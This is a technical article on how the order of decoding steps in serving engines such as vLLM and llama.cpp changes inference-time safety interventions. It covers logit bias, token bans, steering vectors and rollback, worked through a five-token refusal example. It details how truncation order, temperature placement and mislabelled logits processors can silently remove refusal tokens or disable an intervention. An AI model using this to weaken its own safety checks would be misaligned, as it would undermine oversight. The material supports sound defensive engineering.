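# How the order of decoding steps changes inference-time safety interventions in language models

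## How a language model picks its next token, and where safety interventions act

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model, called a serving engine, then uses those scores to choose one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Examples of serving engines are vLLM and llama.cpp. The steps between the scores and the choice make up the decoding pipeline.

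Developers can also make a model safer while it picks its next token, without changing its weights. These inference-time safety interventions include raising the scores of tokens that begin a refusal, banning certain tokens, using a classifier to reweight the options, and altering the model's internal state. They run in the same pipeline as ordinary settings such as temperature, which people mostly choose for style or accuracy. The order of these steps can change what a safety intervention does.

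### From scores to a token

The raw score of a token is its logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities. For a token $v$ with logit $z_v$,

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is about 2.7 times as likely.

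Suppose someone sends a chat model a harmful request, and the model can begin its answer with one of only five tokens. Two of them, "I" and "Sorry", begin refusals, and the other three begin compliance. Real vocabularies can have 100,000 tokens or more, but five are few enough to do the arithmetic by hand, and every later calculation uses the same five.

| First token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 | At T = 1, after top-p 0.9 |
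|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 3.40 | 0.60 | 0.834 | 0.403 | 0.645 |
| "Here" | 2.53 | 0.25 | 0.145 | 0.260 | 0.269 |
| "To" | 1.39 | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.147 | 0.086 |
| "I" | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.116 | 0 |
| "Sorry" | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.074 | 0 |

With no other setting in play, the model opens with a refusal 7% of the time.

Temperature, written $T$, divides every logit before the softmax:

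$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}.$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the tokens' scores and sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. In the example, the chance of a refusal falls to 0.7% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 19% at 2. The ranking of the tokens stays the same because dividing their scores by a positive number cannot reorder them. Model vendors and engines usually set the default temperature between 0.6 and 1.0, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026).

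Most pipelines also truncate, discarding unlikely tokens before sampling. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys et al., 2019) gives the standard reason. A model's vocabulary includes tens of thousands of tokens with low probabilities that the model estimates badly. Their combined probability is high enough that plain sampling repeatedly picks them, which makes the text incoherent. The tokens left after truncation form the candidate set.

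*Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) puts the common rules into one form. Sort the tokens by probability, so that $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$, keep the first $K$, and divide each survivor by the total they retain:

$$P_K(i) = \frac{p_{(i)}}{\sum_{j \le K} p_{(j)}}.$$

The rules differ only in how they choose $K$. Top-k fixes it in advance, $K = k$. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling, takes the smallest $K$ for which

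$$p_{(1)} + \dots + p_{(K)} \ge p.$$

Min-p, from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, ties the cutoff to the most likely token and keeps every $v$ with

$$P(v) \ge m \cdot \max_u P(u),$$

where $m$ is a base value that they advise setting between 0.05 and 0.1.

In the example, top-p 0.9 keeps "Sure", "Here" and "To". The first two total 0.85, and "To" brings the total to 0.93, which passes the threshold. The rule drops both refusal tokens and redistributes their probability among the three tokens that comply. The chance of picking a refusal token falls from 7% to zero, although nobody intended this. Top-k with $k = 3$ has the same effect, while $k = 4$ keeps "I" at 5.1%. Min-p is just as sensitive to its setting. A base value of 0.1 puts the cutoff at 0.06 and removes "I", whereas 0.05 puts it at 0.03 and keeps "I". Both values are within the recommended range.

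Real candidate sets are often smaller than the three tokens in the toy example. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens left after truncation at each step while ten open-weight models wrote long texts. At temperature 1, the median was two tokens under top-p 0.9 and one under min-p 0.1. They did not count candidates for the first token of answers to harmful requests, where the number may well be different.

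What remains is the random draw. The engine generates a random number $r$ between 0 and 1, adds up the candidates' probabilities from the top, and takes the first token at which the running total exceeds $r$:

$$x = \min\Big\{\, i : \sum_{j \le i} P_K(j) > r \,\Big\}.$$

After top-p 0.9, a random number of 0.70 passes over "Sure", whose share ends at 0.645, and lands on "Here". Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the highest score,

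$$x = \arg\max_v z_v,$$

which in the example is "Sure" every time. Users normally request it as temperature 0. The temperature formula has no value there, since it would divide by zero, so engines treat the setting as a convention for greedy decoding.

### What the first token can and cannot stand for

The example tracks the probability that the first token opens a refusal, which is a reasonable quantity to watch in some chat models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. The paper also compares models before and after safety training, and finds that the training changed the probabilities of the first few tokens far more than those of later ones. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*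 (2025) calls the opening tokens of a refusal "safety trigger tokens".

A model can still give a harmful answer after its opening words signal a refusal. When Qi and colleagues forced the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, to start with "I apologize", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 14.4%. Forcing it to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1%. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a similar test in which Llama-3.1-8B was forced to start with a whole refusing clause. The model scored 99.0% for safety on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, but only 74.5% on another set, Sorry-Bench.

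Refusals can also start late. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work in which the first refusing token typically fell within the first 20. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to harmful requests from two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The vast majority of responses opened with words like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse, so a count of refusing first tokens would have scored those refusals as failures. The first token still strongly affected what followed. Forcing a single safety-related token there, such as "Safety", cut the rate of successful attacks from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one.

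The 7% in the example is only a proxy for the safety of the whole answer, because "I" might continue as "I can help with that", and "Here" as "Here is why I won't". It is still useful because anyone can calculate how each step of the pipeline changes it.

### Where the interventions enter

The earliest point of entry lies inside the model. A transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, passes an internal representation through a stack of layers, and the numbers that make up this representation are its activations. A steering vector is a direction that developers add to them. The common recipe, as *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets it out, takes one set of prompts that shows the wanted behaviour and one that shows the unwanted behaviour, and subtracts their mean activations at a chosen layer:

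$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{b}}_{\text{wanted}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{unwanted}}, \qquad \mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \alpha \mathbf{v}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation during a new request and $\alpha$ is the strength. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) obtained a refusal direction this way, from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

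Steering vectors are added to a model's activations before any logits exist and before every step of the decoding pipeline, although people often describe steering as a logit-level method or a decoding step. After the addition, the remaining layers run, and then the unembedding projects the last layer's activations onto the vocabulary to produce logits, as *Angular Steering* (2025) lays out. A given $\alpha$ therefore doesn't correspond to a given change in logits. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect of a fixed vector on the output depends on the hidden state it is added to and on the computation that follows. The vector would change the logits by fixed amounts only if a linear unembedding were the only computation left.

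Loose vocabulary probably explains some of the confusion. For instance, *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reviews activation steering and decoding-time methods as a single family, although it notes that activation steering acts on hidden states. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) use "steering" for both, adding "activation-based" or "logit-level" to distinguish them. Their own logit-level method first selects the model's top-ranked tokens, then adds a constant to the logits of some of them.

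That constant is a logit bias. In general, the engine replaces $z_v$ with $z_v + b_v$ for each listed token, and a positive $b_v$ on "Sorry" makes a refusal more likely. In OpenAI's API, the bias ranges from −100 to 100 and applies to token IDs, not words. A leading space or capital letter can change how a word splits into tokens, so a bias on "Sorry" may not affect "sorry".

A ban, or mask, is the extreme case of editing logits. It sets $z_v = -\infty$, so the softmax gives token $v$ a probability of exactly zero. Repetition penalties also edit logits, by lowering those of tokens already in the text, but their purpose is unrelated to safety.

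Guided decoding brings in a second opinion. A classifier, a reward model (a model trained to score text) or another language model rates the candidate tokens, and the engine reweights them accordingly. In one simple form,

$$P'(v) \propto P(v)\, e^{\beta s(v)},$$

where $s(v)$ is the rating and $\beta$ the strength. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) names two methods that bring a reward signal into the choice of each token, ARGS and Reward-Augmented Decoding. Contrastive decoding works on logits instead. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, tested a version that subtracts a multiple of the logits of a deliberately unsafe model from those of the main one.

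Rollback acts last, on tokens that the engine has already drawn. Hu and colleagues' system holds the newest tokens (40 in the main experiments) in a buffer before the user sees them. A guard model checks the text at intervals. If it flags something unsafe, the system deletes the buffered tokens, returns the language model to its earlier state and generates the passage again, up to a set number of attempts.

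The new attempt also goes through the pipeline. If top-p 0.9 has removed every refusal from the candidate set, as in the example, sampling again at that position will not produce one unless the logits, the settings or the preceding text change. Hu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Without any intervention, 12.3% of their model's responses were harmful. Rolling back and sampling again lowered that to 10.1%, while rolling back and having the model first criticize its own answer in writing lowered it to 4.5%.

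### Steps that commute

Two decoding steps commute if swapping them leaves the final distribution unchanged for all logits. Temperature and top-k commute because top-k depends only on the ranking of tokens, which temperature doesn't change. Temperature also commutes with a ban, which sets a token's logit to minus infinity, because dividing minus infinity by any positive number still gives minus infinity. Top-p and min-p depend on the probabilities themselves, which temperature changes, so it matters whether they run before or after temperature. Inference engines differ in their default order.

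The order of two truncation rules can change the model's output probabilities, even when their settings stay the same and the temperature is fixed at 1. In this example, top-k uses $k = 4$ and top-p uses $p = 0.94$. The first three tokens have a total probability of 0.93. If top-p runs first, this total is just under its threshold, so it keeps "I" as a fourth token. Top-k then has nothing to remove, and the model refuses 5.1% of the time. If top-k runs first, it removes "Sorry" and rescales the other four probabilities. The first three then sum to 0.949, which is above the top-p threshold, so top-p discards "I" and the model never refuses.

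A developer who reports "a logit bias of +5 on refusal tokens" or "a steering vector at strength 8" has named an intervention and its strength, but the same description can fit several procedures with different results, even for a given model and settings. This is because changing the order of some steps in the decoding pipeline changes the outcome. According to OpenAI's API reference, for example, the bias is added to the logits "prior to sampling", which could mean several positions, including before or after top-p. Suppose top-p would exclude the token "Sorry" without the bias. If the bias is added before top-p, it can lift "Sorry" into the candidate set. If it is added after, it has no effect on "Sorry", because top-p has already set that token's logit to minus infinity, and adding 5 or even 100 doesn't change it.

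## Temperature before or after truncation

The order of temperature and truncation can change how often a model refuses, even without a safety intervention. The five-token example illustrates this at a temperature of 2 with top-p 0.9.

If the engine applies temperature first, top-p works on the flattened probabilities: 0.403, 0.260, 0.147, 0.116 and 0.074. The first three add up to only 0.810, so top-p keeps a fourth token, "I", to get past 0.9. After rescaling, the model opens with "I" 12.6% of the time. If the engine truncates first, top-p works on the original probabilities, where "Sure", "Here" and "To" already total 0.93, so it removes "I". Temperature then only redistributes probability among the remaining three tokens.

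| First token | T = 2, temperature first | T = 2, truncation first | T = 0.5, temperature first | T = 0.5, truncation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.435 | 0.497 | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| "Here" | 0.281 | 0.321 | 0.148 | 0.146 |
| "To" | 0.159 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.015 |
| "I" | 0.126 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sorry" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the effect is reversed. The sharpened probabilities of "Sure" and "Here" total 0.978, so top-p drops "To" if temperature comes first and keeps it if truncation comes first. With top-p and min-p, applying temperature first can widen but not narrow the candidate set at temperatures above 1, and can narrow but not widen it below 1. In this example, both orders keep the same three tokens at temperatures between about 0.82 and 1.20, so they give identical results.

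A wider candidate set isn't necessarily safer, because top-p removes unlikely tokens whether they begin a refusal or not. Widening the set raises the probability of whichever behaviour is in the minority at that step. Suppose the labels were reversed, so that three refusing tokens held 93% of the probability and two complying tokens held 7%. At a temperature of 2, the model would open with a refusal every time if truncation came first, but would open with compliance 12.6% of the time if temperature came first.

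The size of the effect has a simple formula. Both orders end with the same temperature-adjusted distribution, restricted to two sets of tokens. One set always contains the other, because temperature doesn't change the ranking. For two sets like these, a lemma in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* gives the distance between the final distributions as

$$d = 1 - \frac{Z_{\text{small}}}{Z_{\text{large}}},$$

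where each $Z$ is the total probability of a set before rescaling. No group of next tokens can differ in probability by more than $d$ between the two orders. In the example, $d$ is 12.6% at a temperature of 2 and 1.5% at 0.5.

### Rules that keep the same tokens at any temperature

Top-k isn't the only rule that commutes with temperature. Another is top-nσ, which keeps every token whose logit lies within $n$ standard deviations of the highest one:

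$$z_v \ge \max_u z_u - n\,\sigma(\mathbf{z}).$$

Dividing every logit by $T$ also divides the maximum and the standard deviation by $T$, so $T$ cancels. In the example the standard deviation is 1.20. With $n = 1$ the cutoff is 2.20, and only "Sure" (3.40) and "Here" (2.53) pass. At a temperature of 2 the cutoff halves to 1.10, the two logits halve to 1.70 and 1.27, and the same two tokens pass. The rule therefore removes both refusal tokens in either order and at any temperature, so making the order irrelevant doesn't by itself protect refusals.

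Min-p does depend on temperature, which is easiest to see in logits. With truncation first, a token survives if its logit is no more than $\ln(1/m)$ below the top one. With temperature first, the condition becomes

$$\max_u z_u - z_v \le T \ln(1/m).$$

With a base value of 0.1, the permitted gap is 2.30 if truncation comes first and 4.61 if temperature comes first at $T = 2$. "I" is 2.48 below "Sure", and "Sorry" is 3.40 below it. Truncating first therefore removes both tokens, while applying temperature first keeps them, and the model then opens with a refusal 19% of the time.

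By the same formula, min-p with base $m$ after temperature keeps the same tokens as min-p with base $m^T$ before it. For example, at a temperature of 2, a base of 0.1 after temperature is equivalent to a base of 0.01 before it. Top-p has no fixed conversion between the two orders, because its cutoff depends on the probabilities of all the tokens.

Two newer rules are less clear-cut. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes cutting the sorted list at the steepest relative drop between neighbouring logits:

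$$i^* = \arg\max_i \frac{z_{(i)} - z_{(i+1)}}{i\,(z_{\max} - z_{\min})}.$$

Temperature scales the numerator and denominator of this fraction equally, so it doesn't change the position of the drop. However, the rule also has a fallback minimum number of tokens, equal to a constant divided by the range of the logits, and this minimum grows in proportion to temperature. The published algorithm avoids the problem by choosing tokens from the raw logits and applying temperature afterwards. An engine that applied temperature first could choose a different set of tokens whenever the fallback determined the set's size.

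The other rule, p-less, can keep different tokens at different temperatures, although La Rosa groups it with Min-k as a method whose selection doesn't depend on temperature. P-less keeps each token whose probability is at least $\sum_u P(u)^2$, the chance that two independent draws would match. Temperature affects this threshold because it is computed from the probabilities. In the example, p-less keeps only "Sure" at temperatures 1 and 2 but adds "Here" at 3. Roush and colleagues found the same effect on real models, where the median number of tokens p-less kept rose from 1 at temperature 1 to 21 at temperature 2.

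### How large the candidate set can become

With a vocabulary of five tokens, top-p can keep at most five, but a real vocabulary has a far longer tail of unlikely tokens. Roush and colleagues tested 29 models in all, with 1 billion to 122 billion parameters, and also counted the candidates left at higher temperatures when temperature was applied first. Under top-p 0.9, the median number of candidates grew from 2 to 41,508 at a temperature of 1.5 and to about 90,000 at 2. Under min-p 0.1, it grew from 1 to only 14 at a temperature of 2.

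When temperature is applied first, top-p can go from keeping one token to keeping most of the vocabulary. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.999 and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over 100,000 others, at $10^{-8}$ each. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of every probability before rescaling. The top token's weight stays close to 1, but each of the others now has a weight of $10^{-4}$, for a combined weight of 10. The top token's share falls to about 9%, and top-p 0.9 keeps about 89,000 tokens. Min-p 0.1 still keeps only one, because each unlikely token has a ten-thousandth of the top token's weight.

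At a temperature of 2, coding agents built on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model fixed 51 of 100 software issues with top-nσ and none with top-p. The top-p agents produced commands that the test software couldn't read, and most of their runs ended within a few turns.

To test whether the growing set of candidates was responsible, Roush and colleagues reversed the order, choosing the candidates at a temperature of 1 and then applying the higher temperature only to them. Four models each wrote 8,000-token stories under both orders, and another language model scored the stories from 1 to 10.

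| Truncation rule | Score at T = 1 | At T = 2, temperature first | At T = 2, truncation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p 0.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| P-less | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Top-H 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Top-k 50 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Top-H limits the entropy, or spread, of the candidate set to a fraction of the full distribution's entropy. Truncating before applying temperature removed the whole loss for Top-H, min-p and p-less, but only part of it for top-p. At a temperature of 1, top-p's candidate set has a median of two tokens but a mean of 73, because top-p keeps many unlikely tokens at steps where the model is uncertain. Raising the temperature afterwards makes those tokens more likely to be drawn.

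Top-k scored the same in both orders, as expected, because it keeps the same 50 tokens either way and its two columns describe the same procedure. It therefore serves as a control, and its matching scores suggest that the gains in the other rows come from changes in the candidate set.

Top-p did much better on LongProc, a set of structured writing tasks graded by fixed rules instead of a judge model. Truncating first raised the score of top-p 0.95 from 1% to 25% at a temperature of 1.5, and the score of a chain of top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05 from 8% to 22% at a temperature of 2. How much the order matters therefore depends on the task as well as the truncation rule.

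The effect also depends on the model. At a temperature of 1.5, Gemma-4-31B kept a median of one token under top-p, while three other models kept between 28,000 and 143,000. Coding agents using Gemma solved about half of their issues under every truncation rule. Roush and colleagues suspect this is because Gemma caps its logits before sampling, though they didn't test the cap separately.

### The effect at ordinary temperatures

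Few people run a chat model at a temperature of 2. La Rosa compared the two orders at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, using 50 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. At 0.7 and 1.0, reversing the order of temperature and truncation (top-p 0.95 or min-p 0.05) changed accuracy by at most 4 points for the seven models in the main comparison.

Even that probably overstates the effect. At a temperature of 1, dividing by $T$ changes nothing, so the two orders are the same procedure and any gap between them is chance. The largest gap in La Rosa's results at 1.0 is 3.7 points, compared with 2.9 at 0.7, where the order could have mattered. So the experiment found no effect on accuracy at 0.7 distinguishable from noise in these seven models.

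Hermes-3-8B, which was not one of the seven, seems to be an exception, but the difference looks like chance. At temperature 0.7, it answered 54.7% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly with top-p first and 41.3% with temperature first. Truncating first at that temperature keeps more unlikely tokens, which would be a surprising cause of a 13-point gain, and min-p showed no difference on the same questions. The result is also the most extreme of 72 comparisons with plain sampling.

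At a temperature of 1.3, however, Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.0% on MMLU-Pro when temperature was applied before top-p and 37.5% when it was applied after. Without truncation it scored 7.0%, mostly because its text became incoherent before it reached an answer. The order mattered less with min-p, where the model scored 39.5% with temperature first and 43.5% with temperature second. Several more robust models showed little difference between the orders even at 1.3. La Rosa's results are consistent with those of Roush and colleagues: the order matters most for quality when the temperature is high enough to make a model sample from the low-probability tail, and models reach that point at different temperatures.

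Neither study measured safety, and accuracy can miss changes in the text because a model can reach the same answer in many ways. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* compared eight pairs of truncation settings on GSM8K, using shared random draws so that the two outputs matched until the settings first made them differ. For some pairs, nearly all the outputs diverged within 256 tokens, yet no accuracy gap exceeded 2.4% of the maximum that this divergence allowed. The order of temperature and truncation could therefore change how often a model opens with a refusal even if it doesn't change test scores.

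### When top-p leaves only one candidate

Below a temperature of 1, the risk is that truncation keeps too few tokens. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) works out when truncation removes every alternative to the most likely token. The paper is about why models get stuck repeating a passage, but its result applies to any position in a text, including the first token of an answer.

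Let $q$ be the probability of the top token before temperature. If top-p comes first with a threshold $p$ above one half, it leaves a single candidate exactly when $q \ge p$. Later temperature changes can't affect this, since a lone candidate always has a probability of 1. If a temperature of 1 or less comes first, a single candidate is guaranteed when

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} \ge T \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

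The left side is the log-odds of the top token. If only one other token is possible, temperature divides these log-odds by $T$, and comparing the result with the log-odds of $p$ gives the condition. If the same remaining probability is split among several tokens, a temperature below 1 leaves them with a smaller total, because it shrinks small probabilities more than large ones, so a single alternative is the worst case.

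With top-p 0.9, a token needs a probability of 0.9 (log-odds of 2.197) to be the only candidate if truncation comes first. Applying a temperature of 0.7 first lowers the probability that guarantees this to 0.823 (log-odds of 1.538). A token below 0.823 can then also be the only candidate if the others are unlikely enough, but it must be at least 4.7 times as likely as its most likely rival.

Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.85 and "Sorry" 0.15. At a temperature of 0.7, truncating first keeps both tokens, and the model opens with "Sorry" 7.7% of the time. Applying temperature first raises "Sure" to 0.923, so top-p discards "Sorry" and the model never opens with it. These are common settings, and the accuracy tests at 0.7 might not have detected the difference. If the two probabilities were swapped, applying temperature first would remove "Sure", the harmful option, instead.

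Chen and Wang checked the theory by repeating short passages up to 200 times in a model's input and computing the probability of another repetition. They found no violations of the formula on the four models for which they compared it with the exact candidate sets at every position. The formula also accounted for at least 99.6% of the positions with a single candidate.

In their measurements, 71% of the passages trapped Gemma-2-2B in a repetition with no way out with top-p 0.9 alone. Applying any temperature after top-p leaves the same lone candidates, but applying a temperature of 0.7 before it raised the share to 89%. For most of the other models, the share was already close to 100%, which left little room for an increase.

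The condition is much stricter above a temperature of 1, because flattening the distribution gives more probability to the long tail of unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 2, the top token needs a probability of at least 0.988 to have any chance of being the only candidate under top-p 0.9. Chen and Wang's bound requires more than 0.9999999 to guarantee this in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The same long tail filled Roush and colleagues' candidate sets with tens of thousands of tokens.

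### When the order can be ignored

The order of temperature and truncation doesn't matter if the temperature is exactly 1, or if the only truncation rule is top-k or top-nσ. It also doesn't matter for greedy decoding with any of the common rules, since they always keep the top token. A rare exception is locally typical sampling, which prefers tokens of average surprise. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* reports that, at a commonly used setting, this rule dropped the top token at 8.8% of steps.

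With top-p or min-p at any other temperature, the order is part of the setting. The two orders may agree at a given step, as they do in the example between 0.82 and 1.20, but that depends on the model's probabilities for the prompt. For accuracy on short questions at a temperature near 0.7, the evidence suggests the difference is too small to matter. That evidence doesn't extend to refusals, where a single token with a probability of a few percent can decide how the answer begins.

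## The order that each serving engine uses

vLLM applies temperature before top-p and min-p, while llama.cpp by default applies it after them, so the same settings can behave differently in the two engines. llama.cpp's default settings are a temperature of 0.8, top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05. In the five-token example, these settings keep "I" in llama.cpp's candidate set, and the model opens with it 3.1% of the time. If a developer copies the four numbers into vLLM, the model never opens with a refusal. Temperature comes first there, and it lowers "I" from 8.3% to 4.5% of the probability of "Sure", just under min-p's cutoff of 5%.

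The order of other steps also varies. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, notes that libraries are especially likely to differ when a request combines repetition penalties with both top-k and top-p.

### vLLM

The documentation and source code of vLLM's current sampler, which belongs to the V1 generation of the engine, give a fixed sequence:

1. Ban every token outside the request's list of allowed tokens, if it has one.
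2. Ban excluded words.
3. Ban the tokens that end the answer until it reaches its minimum length, then add any logit biases. Custom steps that can change the top-scoring token also run at this stage.
4. Apply repetition, frequency and presence penalties.
5. Enforce the limit on the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought.
6. Choose the top-scoring token for greedy requests.
7. Divide the logits by the temperature.
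8. Apply min-p, along with custom steps that never change the top-scoring token.
9. Apply top-k and top-p.
10. Draw a token at random for requests that aren't greedy.

The written summary in the documentation leaves out the fifth step, which appears only in the code.

Logit bias comes before temperature and truncation, so it can bring a token into the candidate set. Temperature divides the bias along with the logits before top-p and min-p are applied. The bias can't restore a token that the first two steps have banned.

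vLLM applies a logit bias before the repetition penalty, so the penalty can weaken the bias. A repetition penalty divides the positive logits of tokens that have already appeared in the text. Suppose "Sorry" has appeared and has a logit of 0, and the developer sets a bias of 5 on it and a repetition penalty of 1.25. vLLM raises the logit to 5 and then divides it by 1.25, which leaves 4. If the penalty came first, the logit would stay at 0, and the bias would then raise it to 5. Frequency and presence penalties subtract from the logit, so applying them before or after the bias gives the same result.

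### The "argmax-invariant" label

vLLM uses the term "logits processor" for a function that edits the logits at each step. Developers can add their own, and a classifier that reweights tokens could run this way. A custom processor has only two possible positions in the sequence above, the third step or the eighth, and a label decides between them.

The argmax is the token with the highest logit. vLLM's *Logits Processors* defines a processor as argmax-invariant if it never changes which token that is. Min-p qualifies because it only removes tokens much less likely than the top one. A processor that forces an answer to end by banning every token except the end marker doesn't qualify, because it may ban the top token. vLLM's code for its built-in processors labels min-p as argmax-invariant, but not logit bias or minimum length.

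The label lets vLLM skip unnecessary work. Greedy decoding needs only the top token, so it doesn't need processors that never change that token. If all the requests in a batch are greedy, vLLM skips the argmax-invariant processors. If only some are, it runs these processors on the whole batch, but by then it has already chosen the greedy tokens, and it discards the random draws for those requests. In both cases, an argmax-invariant processor can't affect a greedy request.

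The developer of a custom processor declares whether it is argmax-invariant, and a wrong label can disable a safety intervention. For example, a processor might add 5 to the logit of "Sorry". With the correct label, it runs in the third step and raises "Sorry" to 5.00, above the 3.40 of "Sure", so greedy decoding opens with a refusal. If the developer wrongly labels it argmax-invariant, vLLM picks "Sure" before the processor runs. A processor that bans "Sure" would fail in the same way if mislabeled, and greedy decoding would still produce the banned token.

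The mislabelled processor still affects sampled requests, which makes the mistake harder to spot. However, its strength changes because it runs after temperature scaling. At a temperature of 2, a bias of 5 from a correctly labelled processor shrinks to 2.5 before sampling, while the same bias from a mislabelled one stays at 5.

vLLM reads the label once, when the engine starts, so a processor can't have one label for some requests and another for the rest. If its settings vary by request and any of them could change the top token, the safe declaration is that it isn't argmax-invariant.

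This interface may not last, since parts of the design are still changing, according to the same page. Another page of the vLLM documentation describes custom processors with a different set of functions. In that version, each processor reports whether it modifies a given request's logits, and the sampler skips the processing when no request in the batch needs it. Developers who upgrade vLLM should recheck a custom processor's position in the decoding order.

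### llama.cpp

llama.cpp builds its pipeline as a chain of samplers, its term for the individual steps. The August 2026 edition of Debian's *llama-server*, the manual for the engine's server program, gives the default order:

penalties → DRY → top-nσ → top-k → locally typical → top-p → min-p → XTC → temperature

DRY penalizes repeated sequences of tokens. XTC ("exclude top choices") sometimes removes the most likely tokens to make the text less predictable. By default, only top-k, top-p, min-p and temperature have any effect, because the other steps are set to values that do nothing.

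Logit bias isn't in this list. In llama.cpp's *sampling.cpp* (build 7593), the engine adds the bias to the front of the chain before it reads the list and adds the random draw at the end, so users can't move either by reordering the list. A log in a code change by Teo (2025) shows the complete sequence, from the raw logits and the bias to temperature and the draw. Steering vectors, which llama.cpp calls control vectors, have a separate option and act inside the model, so reordering the samplers doesn't move them either.

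Both engines therefore apply logit bias before truncation, but llama.cpp applies top-p and min-p while the bias is still at its original size, because it divides by temperature only afterwards.

The two engines also run their truncation rules in different orders, which can change which tokens remain even at a temperature of 1. llama.cpp applies top-p and then min-p, while vLLM applies min-p first. In the five-token example with min-p 0.1 and top-p 0.9, llama.cpp's top-p step keeps "Sure", "Here" and "To", and all three pass min-p. In vLLM, min-p keeps the same three tokens, but top-p then uses their rescaled probabilities. "Sure" and "Here" now total 0.914, which exceeds the 0.9 threshold, so top-p drops "To".

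### Reordering the llama.cpp chain

Users can change the order with the `--samplers` option, which takes a list of names, or with `--sampler-seq`, which takes one letter per sampler. The default sequence is `edskypmxt`, where `t` is temperature and `p` is top-p. Moving `t` before `s` applies temperature before all the truncation rules, much as in vLLM.

The list also determines which samplers run. Ewerlof points out in *Sampling args in llama-server* that setting top-p to 0.5 does nothing if the list doesn't include top-p. Ewerlof's example command sets a presence penalty of 1.5 but omits penalties from the list, so by the same rule that penalty has no effect. A sampler listed twice runs twice, so listing temperature twice at 0.8 would divide the logits by 0.64 in total.

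Greedy decoding depends on the list as well. vLLM chooses the greedy token in a separate step, whereas llama.cpp does it inside the temperature sampler. In llama.cpp's *llama-sampler.cpp*, a temperature of 0 or below makes that sampler keep the highest remaining logit and set all the others to minus infinity. Three consequences follow:

- In the default order, greedy decoding takes the best token that the earlier samplers have left. If XTC is on and has removed the model's first choice, llama.cpp returns another token.
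- If a user moves temperature ahead of the penalties, the penalties can't change a greedy answer, because only one token is left when they run.
- If the list leaves temperature out, a request for temperature 0 doesn't produce greedy decoding. The engine draws at random from whatever the other samplers keep.

A setting called Mirostat replaces most of the chain. It adjusts the truncation boundary after each token to keep the text at a target level of unpredictability. According to the manual, the engine then ignores top-k, top-p and locally typical sampling, but the code actually skips the whole list of samplers, including min-p and the penalties. Only the logit bias, temperature and Mirostat itself remain, and temperature comes before truncation instead of after it.

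The order can also change between releases. In December 2025, *common : restore grammar-based rejection sampling* (ggerganov, 2025) restored an earlier method of enforcing output formats, in which the engine draws a token and then checks it against the format.

### Settings that come with a model

If a user doesn't set temperature or top-p, the engine still uses a value for each, which may come from the model's files. Laboratories often publish recommended settings with a new model. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, these are usually in a file called `generation_config.json`. llama.cpp uses a different format, GGUF, which packs the whole model into one file. Since Teo's change, merged on 25 November 2025, a GGUF file can also include sampling settings. llama.cpp looks for each setting first in the user's command and then in the model file, and uses its own default if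 neither has it.

Teo demonstrated this with a small DeepSeek model whose file stored a temperature of 0.6. When the command didn't set a temperature, llama.cpp ran the model at 0.6 instead of llama.cpp's usual default of 0.8. In the five-token example, this change would lower the chance of opening with a refusal from 3.1% to 1.2%. Someone who swapped one model file for another could see such a drop without changing any setting.

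The rest of the settings in Teo's test came from llama.cpp's defaults (top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05). The model's developers may never have tested that combination, and one reviewer of the change objected to it. Hugging Face Transformers, a Python library for running open models, switches off every sampler that `generation_config.json` doesn't mention, except top-k. The reviewer wrote that vLLM does the same, while llama.cpp leaves unmentioned samplers on at its own default values.

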